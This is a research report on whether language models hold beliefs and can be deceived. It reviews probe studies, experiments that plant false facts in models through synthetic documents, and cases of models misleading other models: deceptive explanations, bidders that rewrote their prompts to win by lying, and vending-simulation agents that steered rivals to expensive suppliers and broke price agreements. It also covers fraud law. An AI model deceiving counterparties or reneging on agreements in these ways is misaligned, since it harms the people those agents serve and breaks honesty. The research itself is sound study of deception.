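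High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe detects truth. In an early attempt, two researchers trained a probe on a network's internal numbers to tell true sentences from false ones, and it was right over 80% of the time on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probe had found a property that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Many other properties also correlate with truth, such as being easy to check online.

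Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing which are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent set of beliefs can't assign high probability to both. However, coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs, because other properties are coherent too. For example, a network could consistently track what most Westerners believe, and a probe that looked only for consistency might pick that up instead of the network's own beliefs.

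In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes to test all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data detected much the same pattern for truth across subjects, which supports uniformity. In an earlier study described by Herrmann and Levinstein, however, the pattern differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

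*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (2026) reports that size alone did not make models' beliefs more logically consistent, though further training on code and mathematics helped. This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, who ranked models by ability, not size. They also measured whether a model's decisions about one fact agreed, not whether its beliefs were logically consistent with one another.

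Whether a model uses an internal state matters most for deception, because a false state that affects nothing can't mislead the target. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers find the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards false. If the model then chooses the newspaper, the state was guiding its choice. Mendozza and Søgaard found that shifting internal states along the direction of truth reliably changed what models did.

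Such tests become harder when nobody knows what else a model's output depends on. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but use them differently.

### Planting a false fact

Another approach is to try to give a model a false belief and see what happens. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F and not 350°F. They compared three methods on a language model called Llama 3.3 70B:

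- Prompting: the researchers stated the false fact as persuasively as possible in the model's instructions.
- Editing: they changed the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact.
- Document training: they trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, papers and other documents in which the fact was true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would apply the fact in other tasks, defend it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents real knowledge. In one test of application, they asked models to write the code for a smart oven and checked whether the wrong temperature appeared there. Models applied the fact after prompting or document training, but mostly did not after editing.

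In one test, a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and argued back. Even after document training, models held blatant falsehoods less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

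Evidence from inside the models was mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true, after either prompting or document training. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate planted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from document training, including every event dated after the model's original training data ended. The model may still have believed the falsehoods these probes detected, since the probes had partly picked up on how unusual the invented documents sounded.

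A selling program can't retrain a buyer, only send it text, so prompting is the method that resembles ordinary deception. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompted beliefs are shallow. But giving up a claim in the face of good evidence, as the purchasing program with a credence does, doesn't mean the claim was never believed. One of the challenges also told the model to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", so a model might drop the claim just because it follows instructions.

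Unlike a message about today's stock, a planted fact about cakes also conflicts with thousands of recipes in the training data. The stock message is better compared with the events after the end of the training data, because the model had no earlier view of those either.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false facts in its prompt more deeply. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the document's fact in a marked field. They then put new false facts in that field. The model counted as believing a fact only if it acted on it without ever mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

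They also looked for signs of private disbelief by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the network's internal states. In the original model, false facts in the field brought up these words. In the trained model, neither true nor false facts did. However, the trained model gave way under pressure more often than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

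This way of counting beliefs suits Sutradhar and Roger's purpose of making a prompted fact work like knowledge the model already had, but it is too strict for judging deception. In one comparison, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt in only 8% of its answers. Suppose a buyer writes "the seller says stock is nearly gone, so I should buy now" and pays $120. It has named its source, just as Ivan's list of beliefs named Donald, but it has still relied on a false claim. Whether the buyer believed the claim depends more on whether it would have waited if it had seen the true stock count.

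A claim's wording can also affect whether a model goes along with it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models with different ways of expressing a belief, some of which persuaded models more consistently than others. Bigger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to rely less on claims in the text they were given. A seller's wording may therefore matter, though less with a capable buyer. As with planted facts, though, a model can repeat a user's claim without accepting it.

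### Belief or performance

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan objects that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", since it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that this confuses what training rewarded with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth because it helped them do so. Likewise, a model might predict the next line of a negotiation better if it kept track of how much stock was left.

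The reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs. Shanahan's objection is also about the model on its own. A purchasing agent that reads a stock feed, pays for parts and finds out what arrives has more ways than the model alone to discover that it was wrong.

A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a published honesty test, in which it was a secret service agent guarding documents and the President asked whether there had been a breach. Gemini assured him that everything was secure. It also described itself snapping to attention and fixing its eyes on him, as a novelist might. Larger and newer models mostly judged the prompts in this test unlikely to occur in real use. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

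By contrast, when a prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company, it was hard to make Gemini give up this identity without convincing evidence or prompts close to those that people use to break a model's safety rules. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the secret service prompt led it to play a part.

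A purchasing agent could believe what a seller tells it or only pretend to. If it takes the whole negotiation for fiction, it might accept "the stock is nearly gone" the way an actor accepts that a cup on stage contains poison, yet drinks from it because he knows it is water. People show what they believe by what they do when they aren't pretending, but a model that only chats does little outside the conversation that could show its beliefs. Smith and colleagues note that for such a model, saying something hardly differs from doing something.

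An agent that spends money gives better evidence of belief, but it might think the payment tool isn't real. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that the exercise is over, asking how much stock it thinks is left, and offering to cancel the order. An agent that had only been playing along should have no reason to keep pretending.

Smith and colleagues also point out that an animal's beliefs are easier to infer from its actions, because one can usually assume that it wants food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same action. The twelve decisions with stated rules in Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly address this problem. They changed the model's assigned goal while the evidence stayed the same, and the strongest models adjusted their choices roughly as instructed. Thormann requires this kind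 of flexibility of a g-belief.

A model that is playing a role can still keep track of false information. To play a careful buyer well, it has to track what the buyer has learned, and a false message changes that record. One could then say that the character has a false belief even if the model doesn't, provided that characters can have beliefs.

### The model, the instance and the persona

Philosophers have proposed several things that might hold the beliefs. One is the model, meaning its trained weights, which are the fixed numbers that determine how it responds. Another is an instance, meaning those weights running on one particular context window, the text the model can read at that moment. A third is a persona, a character that many instances could play, such as the secret service agent.

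Document training changes the weights, so every later instance starts out with the false claim, whereas a seller's message changes only the text in one context window. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. If a seller tells one instance that stock is nearly gone, that claim doesn't reach other instances of the same model.

When the same model plays both buyer and seller, it is also simpler to say that one instance has misled another than that the weights have been deceived. The seller's instance has read that the warehouse is full, while the buyer's has read that it is nearly empty. If the beliefs belonged to the weights, the weights would hold both views at once and would have deceived themselves.

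Smolin and Wilder measured how much a belief depends on the instance, using two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, a model generated five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the fact was. These differed because the model generates words partly at random. The researchers then had the model continue from each piece five times to estimate the fact's probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

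The stated probabilities for the same case were closer together when the answers shared a piece of reasoning, and the shared text explained about half of the variance. Two buyers with the same weights could therefore read the same message from a seller and reach different conclusions about the stock just because their reasoning differed.

In a second version, each model wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and answered all sixteen questions after each one. A model's answers after the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than its answers after different pieces did. But even answers after different pieces usually had some predictive value, as one would expect if instances inherit much of their outlook from the weights. The exact share could differ in other models, since only two were tested and neither was among the strongest.

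This affects how researchers should check for deception. If they ask one instance how much stock is left and watch another decide whether to buy, the two may not agree about the stock. They would do better to let the buyer reason about the offer, then branch from that point, asking for its estimate in one branch and its decision in the other. Likewise, in Diplomacy, the question about Turkey should follow the reasoning that leads to the orders.

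There is less evidence about personas. Gemini's belief that it was Qwen came from its instructions, so one could attribute the belief to the persona or to each instance that read those instructions. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a persona that kept a belief across instances even though neither the weights nor the instructions supplied it.

When an agent has a written memory, an instance can act on a false belief that an earlier instance wrote down. Suppose one instance of a buying agent believes a seller's false message, writes "the part is almost sold out" in its notes and shuts down. The next morning, a new instance that never saw the message reads the note and pays $120 for the part, which is $20 too much. If anything both received the false message and lost the $20, it was the whole agent, made up of the weights, the notes and each instance that used them.

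## Language models misled by other language models

Researchers have run many experiments in which one language model misleads another. Most of these researchers wanted to learn about the deceiver, so they recorded little about the target beyond a wrong answer, a vote or a purchase, any of which a target can produce without believing anything false. A few studies asked the target for its view before and after the other model's messages, but the most thorough of them used moral questions, where it is hard to say which view is false.

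### False explanations of exam questions

Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception*, tested GPT-3.5 and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, all now old models. They used more than 10,000 question-answer pairs from multiple-choice exams in mathematics, statistics, psychology and computer science. A model first judged whether the proposed answer was correct. A deceiver model then wrote an explanation arguing for the wrong verdict, and the first model judged the answer again with no memory of its earlier reply. Each model was tested as both judge and deceiver.

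GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the explanations clearly changed its verdicts.

The misleading explanations may not have changed any beliefs. Without an explanation, Llama-2 7B called 77% of the correct answers true, but it also called 76% of the incorrect ones true. It could hardly tell them apart, so it probably had no belief about most of them for an explanation to change. With the explanations, it called 10% of the correct answers and 96% of the incorrect ones true, because it was giving the verdict that the explanation argued for. Heitkoetter and colleagues define the deception rate as the share of initially right verdicts that turn wrong, so for this model the rate mostly counts lucky guesses that later changed.

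A bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, with no explanation, misled Llama-2 7B more often than any model's explanation did, but it worked much less well on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 must therefore have been responding partly to the arguments, which makes it a better candidate for having been deceived.

The prompts also make the result harder to interpret. Heitkoetter and colleagues told the target that the explanation "justifies the answer", so they were vouching for it. They told the deceiver that the wrong verdict had already been proven right and needed no checking. A deceiver that accepted this was making an honest mistake, which isn't deception under the traditional definition. The researchers also recorded only the target's one-word verdict, and didn't ask how sure it was or have it act on its answer.

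### Votes in a social deduction game

In the game *Among Us*, most players are crewmates who have tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to throw out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all played by one model, Llama 3.2.

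Another model, Gemini, classified what the players said. Of the utterances it labelled deceptive, 91% were equivocations, such as vaguely saying they had been near a room without seeing much. Only 2% were false statements. These categories are rough, since two human coders agreed on only 73% of a sample of 50. Players equivocated more in games with more ejections, but those games also tend to have more meetings and therefore more talk of every kind. No type of deception predicted which side won.

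Milkowski and Weninger measured votes, ejections and wins, but never asked the crewmates whom they suspected. Wins are weak evidence of what the crewmates believed, because impostors can also win without persuading anyone, by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. A vote against an innocent player is somewhat better evidence, but a crewmate may cast one just because another player told it to. Directives, meaning attempts to get others to do something, made up 98% of all utterances.

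Milkowski and Weninger have published the game logs, in which each player wrote down a short memory of recent events and its reasoning before each action. Researchers could still use them to check whether crewmates began to suspect an innocent player after an impostor spoke. The game also announces whether each ejected player was an impostor, so a crewmate that had believed a false accusation should then become more suspicious of the accuser.

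### A client choosing between bids

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile giving its real abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared the bidders' claims with their profiles.

Six models acted as bidders. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. This raised Qwen3-Max's win rate from 12% to 56% when the rules allowed deception. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% when the rules didn't mention deception.

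Ying and colleagues conclude that the bidders learned to win by lying better, but their figures leave room for doubt. The auditor found at least one falsehood in 94% of Qwen3-Max's sessions before the rewrite and 98% afterwards, and the average number of false claims barely changed, from 3.88 to 3.82. The client had therefore read about as many false claims when it was rejecting Qwen3-Max's bids as when it was accepting them. The new lies may have been more convincing, or the bids may have improved in other ways. Giving the client the same winning bid with its false claims corrected could help separate these explanations.

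The client was the target of the false claims, and only its choice was measured. Even if the claims caused that choice, the client may not have believed them. Suppose one bidder promises to finish in ten days and another in thirty, at the same price. A client that thinks the ten-day promise has only a 30% chance of being true will still choose the first bidder if that bidder would take thirty days at worst, because it loses nothing by doing so.

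In the experiment, GPT-4o identified claims as false when it acted as auditor and could see the profiles. A better test would also show the profiles to the client. If the client then chose the other bidder, its original choice would have depended on not knowing the truth, as the behavioural definition of belief by Ward and colleagues requires.

### Rivals in a simulated business

Li and colleagues took their emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated vending-machine market developed by Andon Labs. Inc. reports that, according to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 misled the rival models Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 into using expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap suppliers secret.

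A purchase is better evidence of belief than a vote in a discussion game, since these agents pay with the money that determines their score. But a rival might use an expensive supplier because it knows of no other, even if it doesn't think the price is good. One could check whether it kept looking for cheaper suppliers after the tip, since a rival that believed it had found a bargain would have less reason to look.

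Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes a July 2026 round in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut them, while Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for the third competitor, Kimi K3.

Agents in the simulation can see one another's prices, so a rival that expected GPT-5.6 Sol to keep to the minimum could discover its mistake by checking. A rival that checked and still kept its own price up knew what GPT-5.6 Sol was charging, but might have been wrong about what GPT-5.6 Sol would do next.

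In the emails that Li and colleagues studied, it is hard to tell a lie from a mistake. About 85% of the false claims concerned something that had supposedly already happened, usually a payment or a delivery of goods. The sender could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against its bank records, and in 73% of those cases it had read the records within the previous simulated day. It may have been lying, or it may have misread or forgotten the records.

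Li and colleagues did not measure what the recipients believed, but they found that an agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the other agent's last five emails had been misaligned. The agents may have been retaliating after catching the other side lying, in which case those lies had failed to deceive them. A recipient's bank records would give better evidence of whether it was deceived. An agent that receives a false email about a payment can check whether the money has arrived, so researchers could count how often recipients sent goods without checking.

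### Asking for the target's view before and after

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's views before and after it talked with another model. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and the researchers ran each pairing three times. In some trials the two models debated from opposite sides, and in others one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other by a set method, such as giving information or appealing to empathy.

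Before and after the conversation, the model chose between two opposing statements. In a separate measure, it chose an action, often by selecting a software tool, and another model judged which side the action supported. The table gives the share of cases in which each measure changed under persuasion by information.

| Model | Statement, after debate | Statement, after persuasion | Action, after debate | Action, after persuasion |
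|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often. In both models, statements shifted in the first few rounds, whereas actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Measuring only statements would have overestimated the effect on GPT-5 and underestimated it on Claude Sonnet 4.

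The study has both measures that the others lack, but it isn't a study of false beliefs. A model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma hasn't necessarily made a mistake. One model had accepted each safety request and the other had refused it, so a change there may only mean that a model became more or less willing to help. The researchers took the second measurement straight after the conversation and leave open how long the changes last.

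A related experiment shows why it is hard to attribute a changed answer to a particular claim. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts and then asked them about policy. After reading a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time, and the rate was still 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Apparently, the general slant of a long text can change an answer even without the sentences that address the question directly. A seller's long sales pitch might likewise sway the buyer, even if the buyer ignored the false stock figure in it.

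*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses factual questions, so a model that changes its answer can be plainly wrong. The model answers yes or no, rates its confidence from 0 to 5, and then receives misinformation over several turns. In one example, a model correctly answered that elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal, then abandoned that answer on the third turn. The researchers confirmed each change with a second, implicit check. The confidence rating brings this close to measuring a credence, but the model has no way to act on its new answer to a question about elves.

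### What else could explain a changed answer

A target may give a new answer because it defers to a confident message. Deference doesn't rule out belief, since people learn most of what they know about distant places by taking someone else's word for it. But a target that believes three parts are left should also expect a late customer to get none, and should look for another supplier if it needs ten. If it repeats the figure but draws neither conclusion, as Llama-2 7B might have done, there is little reason to say it believes the figure.

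The target may also be following an instruction. The directives in *Among Us* raise this possibility, as does the fake administrator's command in Diplomacy, which changed more of the players' labels than lying did. An instruction to buy should work about equally well at any price the buyer can afford, but a belief about stock should make the buyer pay only up to a certain price.

It is harder to rule out that the model is only pretending to be deceived, because a model that plays a deceived buyer well will act just as a deceived buyer would. Debates may encourage this pretense because each side has a role to play.

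Finally, the answer may have changed by chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice in a row. Researchers can measure how often the answer changes without deception by replacing the deceiver's messages with an unrelated conversation of the same length and asking the question before and after it.

### A test that could show deception

None of these experiments combines a false factual claim, a measure of credence before and after the claim is made, and an action that depends on that credence. A version of the purchasing example with a language model as the buyer could combine all three.

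The buyer can order a part today or wait until tomorrow, and the expected cost of waiting is again 100 + 50*c* dollars, where *c* is its credence that the part will sell out. The buyer has records showing that this part sells out on half of all days, so *c* should start near 0.5.

The seller then sends a message that says either "3 left" or "4,000 left" and is otherwise identical across trials. For each message, the warehouse holds 3 parts in half of the trials and 4,000 in the other half, so each message is true half the time. This lets the researchers separate the effect of a false message from the effect of news that stock is low, which they couldn't do by comparing only a false "3 left" with a true "4,000 left". The buyer can't see the warehouse, so its credence should depend on the number in the message and not on the real stock. If it does depend on the real stock, the buyer has received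 information about the stock from some other clue.

The researchers ask the buyer for *c* before and after the message, in copies of the conversation that the seller never sees. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it has just produced, so the buyer reasons about the message first. Then one copy states its credence and another decides whether to buy, so that the question about credence can't influence the decision.

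Suppose *c* rises to 0.8 after "3 left" and falls to 0.1 after "4,000 left". A buyer that acts on these credences would make the following choices:

| | No message | "3 left" | "4,000 left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the part will sell out | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $125 | $140 | $105 |
| Offered at $115 | Buy | Buy | Wait |
| Offered at $135 | Wait | Buy | Wait |
| Offered at $145 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

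A buyer that treats "3 left" as an order to buy would also buy at $145. One that repeats the seller's figure without using it would make the same choices as it would with no message. The "4,000 left" column is useful because a false reassurance should make the buyer wait, and neither urgency nor a familiar sales phrase could explain waiting. If the warehouse actually holds 3 parts and they sell out overnight, a buyer that turned down an offer of $115 pays $150 elsewhere, $35 more.

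The test with fixed messages shows whether a false claim can give the buyer a false belief that guides its choice. To show that another model can deceive the buyer, the researchers would repeat the test with a selling model that has read the warehouse count and writes its own messages. If their definition of deception requires intent, they would also have to show that the seller meant to mislead. True and false messages would no longer have the same wording, so the researchers would compare the results with those from the fixed messages.

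In the last step, after the buyer has ordered at $135, it receives a count from a warehouse feed that the seller can't change and an offer to cancel for free. If the count is 4,000, a buyer that had believed "3 left" should become less confident in that claim and cancel. If the count is 3, it should keep the order. A buyer that cancels in both cases is probably treating the offer as a hint to cancel. To check whether buyers are only playing along, the researchers would end the exercise for some of them before the count arrives and ask them about the stock again. A buyer that had only been acting might say that there was never a warehouse.

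## How fraud law and AI honesty rules treat a deceived machine

English lawyers had to deal with people cheating ticket machines, which have no beliefs, long before anyone tested language models. Some of the old offences, such as obtaining services by deception, required the offender to have deceived someone. If nobody can deceive a machine, cheating one was not an offence of this kind.

### A machine has no mind

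A digest of *Davies v Flackett* (1973) gives the traditional view that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. The digest adds that this may not hold for the Theft Acts, so the case is weak authority on offences under them. A defence lawyer writing in *The Fraud Act 2006* also says that a railway station ticket machine cannot be deceived, and cites a later extradition case, *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison*.

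The government accepted this view and treated it as a loophole. In a written statement (Hansard, 2004), a minister gave the example of someone who enters false details on the internet to get data that costs money. That person had not obtained a service by deception, because there was no mind to deceive.

The old law had a similar problem with people. A shop assistant who takes a payment card may not care whether the customer has any right to use it. In two cases, from 1977 and 1982, the House of Lords was willing to infer that a merchant would not want to take part in a fraud on the card issuer, and therefore that the customer had deceived the merchant. Defence lawyers responded by cross-examining merchants to show that they had given no thought to the matter. If they hadn't, the false representation had not affected their minds. A merchant who gave it no thought resembles the phrase-matching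 program, which pays without forming any view of the stock.

The *Fraud Act 2006* solved both problems by removing the target's state of mind from the offence. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss. Nobody has to believe the representation, and the gain or loss doesn't have to happen. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, it doesn't matter whether a merchant who accepts a card is deceived.

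Under subsection 5, a person can make a representation by submitting it "to any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved. Entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine is one example.

In *Fraud* (2002), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a new fraud offence. It thought a provision on machines was unnecessary, although it accepted that the law was unclear on whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. The government added the provision anyway, reasoning that it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently just because only software received it.

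Under English law, a court therefore doesn't have to decide whether a machine can be deceived. Liability for fraud depends on what the signaller did and knew, and none of the four questions about the target matters. Suppose a woman sets up a selling program to tell buyers that stock is nearly gone, knowing that the warehouse is full and hoping to make an extra $20. If a jury finds this dishonest, she has committed fraud whether the buyer is the program with a credence or the phrase-matcher, and even if the buyer ignores the message.

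The hard cases now concern what the signaller knows. A representation is false under section 2 only if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. If a selling program learns by itself that "nearly gone" raises sales, its owner may not know that it sends the phrase even when the warehouse is full. An owner who suspects this is easier to prosecute, because knowing that a statement might be untrue is enough.

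### Orders meant to mislead trading programs

In the United States, the main federal offence for electronic fraud is wire fraud, which requires misrepresenting or concealing a material fact to get money or property. The statute has no subsection on machines, so courts have had to work out what counts as a false statement when programs trade with each other.

Some of the clearest cases involve spoofing, which means placing orders on an exchange with the intention of cancelling them. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used a program that did this in 2011. To buy slightly below the market price, such a program places a small buy order, along with large sell orders that it is set to cancel. Other traders' programs treat the large orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells to the small order. The spoofing program cancels the large orders a fraction of a second later,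 then reverses the process to sell at a profit.

In *United States v. Coscia*, prosecutors said the large orders had given other traders a false picture of supply and demand. Coscia replied that his orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have traded against them. A jury convicted him in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 because, when he placed the large orders, he intended to cancel them. In a later spoofing case, *United States v. Chanu*, the same court held that such orders can be fraudulent because they convey "false and misleading information regarding supply or demand".

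Neither side's argument in *Coscia* required showing that a trading program had beliefs. Some programs that react to spoofed orders might have them. One that forecasts the price from the orders on both sides, and trades on that forecast, resembles the purchasing program with its credence. Another might sell whenever sell orders outnumber buy orders by three to one, which makes it more like the phrase-matcher. In both cases the spoofer has the same intention, and the firm that owns the program loses money in the same way.

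### The bait for the sandwich bots

A more recent American case involved programs on both sides of the trade and a third in between. It took place on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that records transactions in blocks on a public ledger. Transactions usually wait in a public queue before they enter a block, and some trading programs, called sandwich bots, search that queue for large purchases. If a waiting purchase will push the price of a token from $1.00 to $1.10, the bot buys just before it at about $1.00 and sells just after it at about $1.10. The person who placed the order pays more as a result.

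In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set a trap for these bots. They ran a validator, one of the computers that propose new blocks. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe how the trap worked:

1. The brothers placed eight purchases in the queue as bait, timed for their validator's turn to propose a block.
2. Several bots prepared to buy the same tokens just before the bait purchases and sell them just after.
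3. A program called a relay held the planned block and was supposed to keep its contents hidden until the validator had committed itself by signing. The brothers' validator signed a version with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
4. The network rejected the invalid block. This gave the brothers time to propose their own, in which they kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens.
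5. The bots' purchases drove up the price, the brothers sold at the top, and the bots were left with tokens worth almost nothing.

The bots lost about $25 million. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, Ethereum's currency.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and other crimes, and treated the traders who ran the bots as the victims. According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, they argued at trial that the brothers had deceived the traders by "holding themselves out as an honest validator". Prosecutors also claimed in the indictment that the false signature had tricked the relay.

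The defence denied that anyone had been deceived. In the *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the brothers' lawyers argued that the traders had never dealt with the brothers and that the traders' bots had only made the trades they were programmed to make. They also argued that the relay was "merely a program" and that nobody had tricked it if its public code allowed it to release the block. At trial, the defence said that validators are code too, and that code can't pose as honest or dishonest.

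The memorandum also describes an earlier trap that led to no prosecution. A trader created a token called Salmonella, which looked normal but paid sellers other than its owner only 10% of the expected amount. He placed bait purchases of the token in the queue, and sandwich bots bought it and couldn't get their money back. He then publicly explained how he had done it. One of his victims later used a similar trap on other bots.

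### Why the judge acquitted the brothers

The first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers because the prosecution had not proved a material misrepresentation. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives her reasons. The bait purchases carried no promise that they would go through in any particular group of transactions, and they did go through less than a minute later. The prosecution also had not shown that a validator's signature is a promise to publish a valid block, since it could equally be a commitment to propose the block or pay a penalty.

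Clarke also distinguished the case from spoofing, the practice of placing orders one intends to cancel. Regulated exchanges prohibit spoofing, so an order there implies that the trader means to go through with it. No comparable rules bound the brothers on Ethereum. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, had made the same argument in a brief supporting them. On this reasoning, what a signal implies depends partly on the rules that apply where it is sent.

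The missing promise would have been just as much of a problem for the prosecution if human traders had watched the queue and fallen for the same bait, so the acquittal does not mean that bots have no minds to deceive. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that Clarke also left open whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some crime that prosecutors had not charged.

Her reason for dismissing the zeroed fields is close to the report's fourth question, whether a state guides what the target does. She found that the fields had no effect on the relay's behaviour, because the relay never checked them. The relay had no state that represented whether the block was valid, so it could not hold a false belief about the block's validity. The brothers had exploited a fault, as the seller did with the malformed price field.

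The bots are better candidates for having been deceived. If a bot calculated its profit from the price it expected after the bait purchase, it was forecasting that the purchase would follow its own. That forecast was false, and the brothers' bait had caused it. If the bot had been given the block that the brothers eventually published, it would have calculated a loss and not bought. A bot that bought ahead of every large order would have lost the same money without forecasting anything.

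Deception doesn't require a false statement. A homeowner can deceive a burglar by leaving the lights on while she is away. So the brothers may have deceived some of the bots without committing wire fraud. In England, a person can also commit fraud without deceiving anyone or anything. Someone who uses a stolen card at a chip-and-PIN machine commits fraud even if nothing in the machine amounts to a belief.

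### What AI developers' rules cover

Courts decide whom to punish after the event, while AI developers write rules in advance for how their models should behave. If such a rule bans only deception, the selling program could falsely tell the phrase-matcher every day for a year that stock was nearly gone without breaking the rule.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. Creating a misleading impression through true statements also counts as deception. Since a lie doesn't have to be believed, the ban on lying can apply even when the audience has no beliefs. However, "anyone" could mean only people or also include another company's buying agent.

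The constitution also says that Claude should by default treat the agents it works with as colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, while staying alert to ones that may be mistaken or ill-intentioned. It suggests judging a message between agents by whether the humans Claude works for would approve of it if they fully understood it. This test helps catch agents that conspire against their own users, but it gives weaker protection to the other side in a sale, because a selling agent's owner might fully understand a false message about stock and approve of it. The buyer would then have to rely on the ban on lying.

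The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, instead state that by default the assistant should not mislead the user, either by saying something it knows is untrue or by withholding information that would change the user's understanding. Text from tools or other outside sources has no authority by default, so an assistant should not obey an instruction just because it appears in another agent's message. That rule protects a buying agent from a seller's orders but doesn't stop it from believing the seller's false claims. A selling agent's duty to be honest with its user also doesn't clearly extend to a buying program that works for somebody else.

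### Granting the program beliefs

One way to close the gap is to accept that some programs have beliefs and ban deceiving them. If the purchasing program's credence *c* counts as a belief, the seller that made it pay $20 too much has broken the rule, even if no person read the message.

The phrase-matcher's owner loses the same $20 and gets no protection. A seller usually can't see which kind of program it is dealing with, so whether its message breaks the rule would depend on code it has never read. The seller could also claim in its defense that it took every buyer for a phrase-matcher. A rule against *trying* to deceive would not help much, because a seller that thinks a buyer has no beliefs can't be trying to give it a false one.

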